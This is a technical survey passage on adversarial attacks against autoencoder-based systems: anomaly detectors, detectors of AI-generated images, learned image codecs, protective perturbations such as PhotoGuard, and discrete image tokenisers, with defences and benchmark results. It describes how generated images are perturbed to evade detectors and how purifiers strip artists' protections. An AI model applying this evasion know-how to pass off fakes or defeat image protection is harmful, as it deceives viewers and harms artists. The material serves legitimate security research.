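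Trained autoencoders are easier to evade than this, because they often reconstruct inputs unlike their training data. *ARAE* (2020) gives the example of a baseline autoencoder that was trained only on handwritten 8s but also reconstructed a 1 perfectly. A detector based on its reconstruction error would miss the 1 even without an attack. The paper attributes this to low-level features, which are enough to rebuild almost any image, and uses adversarial training to discourage them. It reports that the resulting detector matches or beats the leading methods of the time on clean images, and does much better than one of them on adversarial examples. Adversarial training may suit detection better than compression, since a detector benefits when the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly.

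Researchers usually score detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an anomaly detector, this is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher reconstruction error than a random normal input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Hidden anomalies and false alarms both lower the AUROC, so a study that perturbs both classes and reports only this number does not show which failure occurred, a difference that would matter to a bank or a factory.

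### Detectors of generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images also use reconstruction error, but they flag images whose error is low. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates a latent and then decodes it into a picture. The model's autoencoder tends to reconstruct that picture more accurately than a photograph, because the picture came from its own decoder. To pass a generated image off as a photograph, an attacker has to raise the error, which is easier than lowering it.

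Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer tested three detectors of this kind in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. AEROBLADE measures the error with LPIPS. HFI subtracts the error of a slightly blurred copy, so that plain backgrounds count for less. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but has little effect on photographs. The (1 + L)‖δ‖ bound does not apply directly to these scores, because LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in another neural network. A bound would also have to include that network's Lipschitz constant.

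The test set had 100 photographs and 300 images from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The detectors used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, either individually or as an ensemble that takes the smallest of the three errors. Demchenko and colleagues perturbed only the generated images. One attack moved the latent, and the other raised the LPIPS error directly.

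When each pixel could change by up to 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below for all three detectors and all three generators. RDD was the most robust detector and AEROBLADE the least. The direct attack on the error was clearly stronger than the latent attack. Against HFI with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, the latent attack levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.4, and larger perturbations slightly improved detection.

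An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to have larger errors than real photographs. A detector could therefore also flag images with unusually large errors. This would catch attacks that raise the error too far, but an attacker who knew the rule could aim for the error of a typical photograph.

Attacks also transferred between detectors, which were all tested on the same perturbed images, and between autoencoders. Perturbations computed for one autoencoder still worked when a detector used another, though less well than when the two matched. An attacker therefore does not need to know exactly which autoencoders a detector uses, and one who generates a picture with an open model already has that model's autoencoder, which matters most.

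JPEG compression and blurring did not reliably undo the attack. Light compression improved detection a little, presumably by damaging the perturbation, but the harm from stronger compression outweighed this benefit. The distortions also made the detectors worse on unattacked images, so part of the attack's apparent persistence comes from the detectors performing poorly on degraded images.

It is less clear how visible the perturbations are. At 3/255, the attacked images scored about 0.96 out of 1 on SSIM. Their LPIPS distance from the originals was about 0.24 for the latent attack and 0.38 for the direct one. Demchenko and colleagues say the direct attack "becomes more apparent", so their description of the perturbations as imperceptible better fits the weaker, latent attack.

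RDD's second score, which the main tests left out, may offer a defence. It measures how accurately the generator's diffusion model can denoise the image's latent. On 100 Midjourney images, this score became more useful as the perturbations grew, because they moved the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. Adding it restored some of the detection performance, mainly against the latent attack. But neither attack tried to control this score, and an adaptive attack might defeat it too.

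### How an attack inflates a compressed file

A learned codec is an autoencoder that rounds its latent numbers and stores them as a string of bits. An entropy model predicts how likely each rounded value is, and a value of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Training minimises

rate + λ · distortion,

where the rate is the expected number of bits, the distortion is usually the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets the balance. An attacker can target either term.

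An attacker who wants to inflate the file looks for a perturbation that makes the latent improbable under the entropy model. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a latent that rounds to 0 takes 1.4 bits and one that rounds to 5 takes 18. Confident predictions are the most vulnerable. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a 0 takes only 0.02 bits but a 1 takes 7.3, about 400 times as many. A small Lipschitz constant for the whole codec does not limit this growth, because it does not constrain the predicted probabilities.

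In *MALICE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked six codec designs at six quality levels each, using 24 photographs and changing pixels by 7/255 on average. The table shows how many times larger the attacks made the files for five of the designs.

| Entropy model and design | Lowest quality | Highest quality |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Hyperprior | 4.7 | 21.0 |
| Hyperprior and context | 56.3 | 17.1 |
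| The same, with residual blocks | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| The same, with residual blocks and attention | 2.8 | 8.6 |

A factorised model gives each latent a fixed distribution. A hyperprior adapts the distributions to the image by sending a little extra information, and a context model also uses the latents already decoded. Both refinements predict the latents of ordinary images more sharply and so use fewer bits, but the arithmetic above suggests why they fail so badly when the predictions are wrong. For this reason, Liu and colleagues designed a more resistant codec by adding attention to the factorised model. The ratios need care, since a codec that compresses hard starts from a small file, which can grow by a larger factor.

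The attack hardly affected the pictures at the lowest quality, but at the highest it lowered the PSNR, a logarithmic measure of accuracy in decibels, by 11 to 16 per cent in five designs and by 43 per cent in the sixth. Some of this loss comes from the perturbation already in the input, because Liu and colleagues compared the output with the clean original. A codec that copied the attacked picture perfectly would still score only about 31 decibels at this budget.

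The attacker in these experiments had the codec's weights. When the attacker lacked them and used a substitute network modelled on JPEG, the largest growth was about twofold. But keeping the weights secret is not a realistic protection for a standard codec, because senders and recipients everywhere need the same model.

### Attacks on the decoded picture

Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, ran a maximum-damage attack on full-resolution photographs and found severe distortion in learned codecs of every design, training loss and quality level they tried. They also found that, even without an attack, 50 rounds of compression and decompression with a standard learned codec produced visible damage that ordinary JPEG did not. Pictures on the internet often go through repeated compression, so small errors can build up in the same way as a deliberate perturbation.

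Attacks on image quality can also make the compressed file larger or smaller. In *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024), a one-step attack on quality made some files smaller, especially with low-quality models, while a many-step attack on high-quality models made them larger. The worst one-step attacks raised the distortion by 30 per cent and the file size about 19-fold, so file size was by far the easier target for one-step attacks.

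*Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) is the first large test of JPEG AI, the first international standard for end-to-end neural image compression. It compares versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 with other learned codecs under six attacks. JPEG AI was relatively robust, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. Perturbations computed for one version also worked on others, so an attacker could prepare them before a new version came out. Even attacks that targeted only image quality made files larger, which Kovalev and colleagues attributed to the noisier structure of the attacked images.

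*NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group, extended the comparison to version 7.1. The benchmark has since grown to eight attacks and nine defences. It reports two scores based on VMAF, a measure of perceived quality from 0 to 100. Amplification is how much compression increases the difference between the clean and attacked pictures. Lost fidelity is how much less faithfully the codec reproduces the attacked picture than the clean one. The table gives averages for attacks that maximised the reconstruction error.

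| Codec | Amplification | Lost fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high operating point | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base operating point | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Cheng2020 (anchor) | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 |

JPEG AI's high operating point, which uses a more complex decoder, is among the best codecs for fidelity but only in the middle for amplification, so the choice of score affects the ranking. The notation also makes the studies harder to compare, because Bychkov and colleagues use Δ for amplification, while Kovalev and colleagues use it for lost fidelity. The earlier study found the high operating point less robust than the base one, the opposite of the result for version 7.1. The different scores cannot explain the reversal, since the high operating point does better than the base one on both scores in the newer study. Changes to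 the codec or to the mix of attacks could explain it.

CDC, which decodes with a diffusion model, did worst in both studies. HiFiC, trained against a network that judges whether pictures look real, was also weak. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that generative codecs depend on a latent for the whole image, so a small shift in it can affect every part of the picture. They also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a codec's size and how well attacks on it succeed. But within a family, the larger models usually operate at higher bitrates and keep more fine detail, including details of the perturbation that smaller models blur away. Size may therefore matter less than how much each model blurs.

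A codec that resists one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another. The MBT-2018 family withstood attacks on quality well but was the most vulnerable to attacks on file size. MBT-2018 is a hyperprior design with a context model, the same type of codec whose files grew 56-fold in *MALICE*.

### Defending a codec

Chen and Ma recommend two defences, adversarial training and geometric self-ensemble. Adversarial training fine-tunes an existing codec on attacked images, and it also removed the visible damage from repeated compression. Geometric self-ensemble compresses eight flipped and rotated versions of the image and keeps the one with the smallest reconstruction error. They reject shrinking the image or reducing its colour depth before compression, because this lowers quality even when there is no attack.

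Self-ensemble works because the sender still has the input and can compare it with the decoded result. If the codec is accurate, this comparison detects any small perturbation that does severe damage, by the earlier inequality between damage and reconstruction error. A sender could therefore decode each file before sending it and fall back on an older codec if the error or the file size were abnormal. This would add a decoding step for every picture.

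Bychkov and colleagues tested defences against adaptive attacks, and two purifiers, DiffPure and DISCO, were among the best. A purifier cleans the image before the codec processes it. DiffPure does this by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model. Flipping the image also helped. But the purifiers introduced errors of their own, so for some codecs the undefended version still gave better quality for its file size, even on attacked images. The researchers found no publicly available codec with adversarial training, so the benchmark does not cover this defence, which changes the codec most directly.

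### Protecting photographs from image generators

A latent diffusion model edits a photograph by encoding it, changing the latent through repeated denoising, and decoding the result. The encoder is a convenient target because everything after it depends on its output. An attack on the encoder alone needs derivatives through only that network, not through the many denoising steps, and the attacker does not need to know what edit the user will request.

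PhotoGuard uses a targeted latent attack to protect photographs from being edited by diffusion models. As *IMPRESS* (2023) describes it, the tool adds a perturbation to a picture before the owner publishes it, so that the encoder maps the picture close to the latent of a plain grey image or random noise. A diffusion model that starts from the wrong latent should produce a poor edit. A stronger version of PhotoGuard attacks the whole diffusion process, including the prompt, but takes more computation.

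The owner has to choose the perturbation before knowing what anyone will do to the picture. *BlurGuard* (2025), which proposes a more resistant form of protection, points out that this reverses the usual situation, in which the attacker can adapt the perturbation to the purifier. Once a protected photograph is public, the person who wants to edit it can try one purifier after another.

*DiffusionGuard* (2024), another successor to PhotoGuard, notes that any operation that alters the pixels may damage a protective perturbation, because the perturbation is optimised for their exact values. It tests protected images after routine processing such as JPEG compression, and cropping and resizing. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes two stronger purifiers that target the perturbation itself. GridPure adapts DiffPure to large images by working on patches, and LightShed learns the pattern that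 a particular protection tool leaves and subtracts it. A widely used tool provides plenty of examples for LightShed to learn from. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies LightShed to Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that artists use to protect their work from AI training.

If the purified picture differs from the clean one by ρ, their latents differ by at most L_E · ‖ρ‖, where L_E is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The purifier only has to bring the latent close enough to the clean one for a usable edit, and someone making a fake may tolerate a slight loss of detail.

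Protection must also work against editing models that the owner did not anticipate. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* therefore counts a protection as effective only if edits remain poor after purification and with a different editing model. This is a much harder test than spoiling an edit by a known model. The perturbations against image detectors survived JPEG compression better than this might suggest, but they only had to keep the reconstruction error near or above that of a photograph, which is easier than keeping the latent near a particular target, as PhotoGuard's encoder attack must. An owner can expect protective noise to make editing harder for someone who uses a known model directly, but should not rely on it once the picture is public.

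### Discrete latents

Many recent image systems replace each latent vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and pass on that entry's number as a token. This rounding step has no useful gradient, because the token stays the same until the latent crosses a boundary and then jumps. Because of the jump, it also has no Lipschitz constant. With codes at 0 and 1, the latents 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart but their codes are 1 apart, and the ratio of the code distance to the latent distance grows without limit as the latents approach the boundary from opposite sides.

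Lipschitz constants still help on either side of the rounding step. Suppose a latent h lies at distance d₁ from its nearest code and d₂ from the second nearest. Its token cannot change unless h moves by at least (d₂ − d₁)/2, so a perturbation of norm below (d₂ − d₁)/(2L_E) leaves that token as it was. If no token changes, the output does not change at all. For larger perturbations, let Q(h) be the code for h, and let q and q′ be the distances from the clean latent h and the attacked latent h′ to their codes. Then

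‖Q(h′) − Q(h)‖ ≤ ‖h′ − h‖ + q + q′.

Multiplying the right side by the decoder's Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound on the damage to the output. With a fine codebook, q and q′ are small, so switching to a neighbouring code does little harm, and an attacker has to move the latent a long way to cause serious damage.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attack the latent before it is rounded, because the rounding step has no usable gradient. To attack a complete system, they use the straight-through estimator, a common approximation that passes gradients through the rounding step as if it were not there. On a ten-class image task, the attack on the tokeniser alone often did nearly as well as one that used the labels and the whole classifier.

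They then fine-tuned the encoder so that its latents for images perturbed by up to 8/255 per pixel stayed close to the original encoder's latents for clean ones. They kept the codebook and everything after it fixed. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, under attacks on the complete systems. TiTok and UniTok are tokenisers.

| System | Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
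| TiTok, classification and retrieval | Original | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| TiTok, classification and retrieval | Fine-tuned | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| UniTok, classification | Original | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, classification | Fine-tuned | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| UniTok, questions about images | Original | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| UniTok, questions about images | Fine-tuned | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |

The gains carried over to tasks that the fine-tuning had not used, but clean accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. Training a whole classifier adversarially worked better on its own task but made the tokeniser much worse for others. These scores measure only labels and answers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also judged reconstructions by eye, and found that attacks with similar effects on classification heavily distorted TiTok's pictures but left the subjects easy to recognise in pictures from another tokeniser,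 FlexTok.

The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of harm. Even failed attacks on the original TiTok encoders changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested this with two attacks on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and images of skin. Both attacks pushed latents across the boundaries between codes, but one stopped once a token had changed. Both changed about 99 per cent of the tokens for MedITok, a medical tokeniser. A classifier applied to the quantised latents had an AUROC of 0.92 on clean images, 0.87 under the attack that stopped at the boundary and 0.24 under the attack that continued. The continuing attack moved the latents about twice as far, which fits the inequality above.

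The same two attacks had very different effects on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its encoder. With a larger budget, 98 per cent of its answers survived the attack that stopped at the boundary, but 1 per cent survived the other. The other attack made the model report severe disease in a healthy retina and call a malignant skin lesion benign. The attack used only the public tokeniser, without access to the question or the language model. The test covered 99 answers and one model.

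Whether a tokeniser looked robust depended on whether the classifier after it used the decoded pictures or the latents. An attack that used the diagnosis and worked through the decoder lowered the AUROC of classifiers on the decoded pictures to 0.013 or less for all four tokenisers, while classifiers on the latents kept 0.74 to 0.78. The attack that ignored the diagnosis had the opposite effect on MedITok, harming the classifier on the latents more than the one on the decoded pictures. Part of the first result probably comes from the classifiers themselves, because attacking them directly, without a tokeniser, also brought their AUROC to zero, and a faithful reconstruction would have preserved such a perturbation. Users of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to interpret language models, likewise need to know whether the latents are stable as well as the reconstruction.

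None of the six defences that Loughzali and colleagues tried protected both uses for every tokeniser. Under the continuing attack at the larger budget, fine-tuning MedITok's decoder raised the AUROC on decoded pictures from 0.70 to 0.87, but it could not help a classifier that uses the latents, because they are produced before the decoder runs. Adding noise to the input raised that classifier's AUROC from 0.10 to 0.83 but did almost nothing for two of the other tokenisers. When the attacker optimised directly against the fine-tuned encoders and decoders, the AUROC on decoded pictures fell to about zero for the three tokenisers with learned codebooks.

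One defence used randomised smoothing, with noise added at the rounding step, to certify robustness. For a tokeniser that rounds each latent number to fixed levels, it certified at least 98 per cent of the images on two of the three datasets, but accuracy on those two datasets was exactly 50 per cent, no better than guessing.
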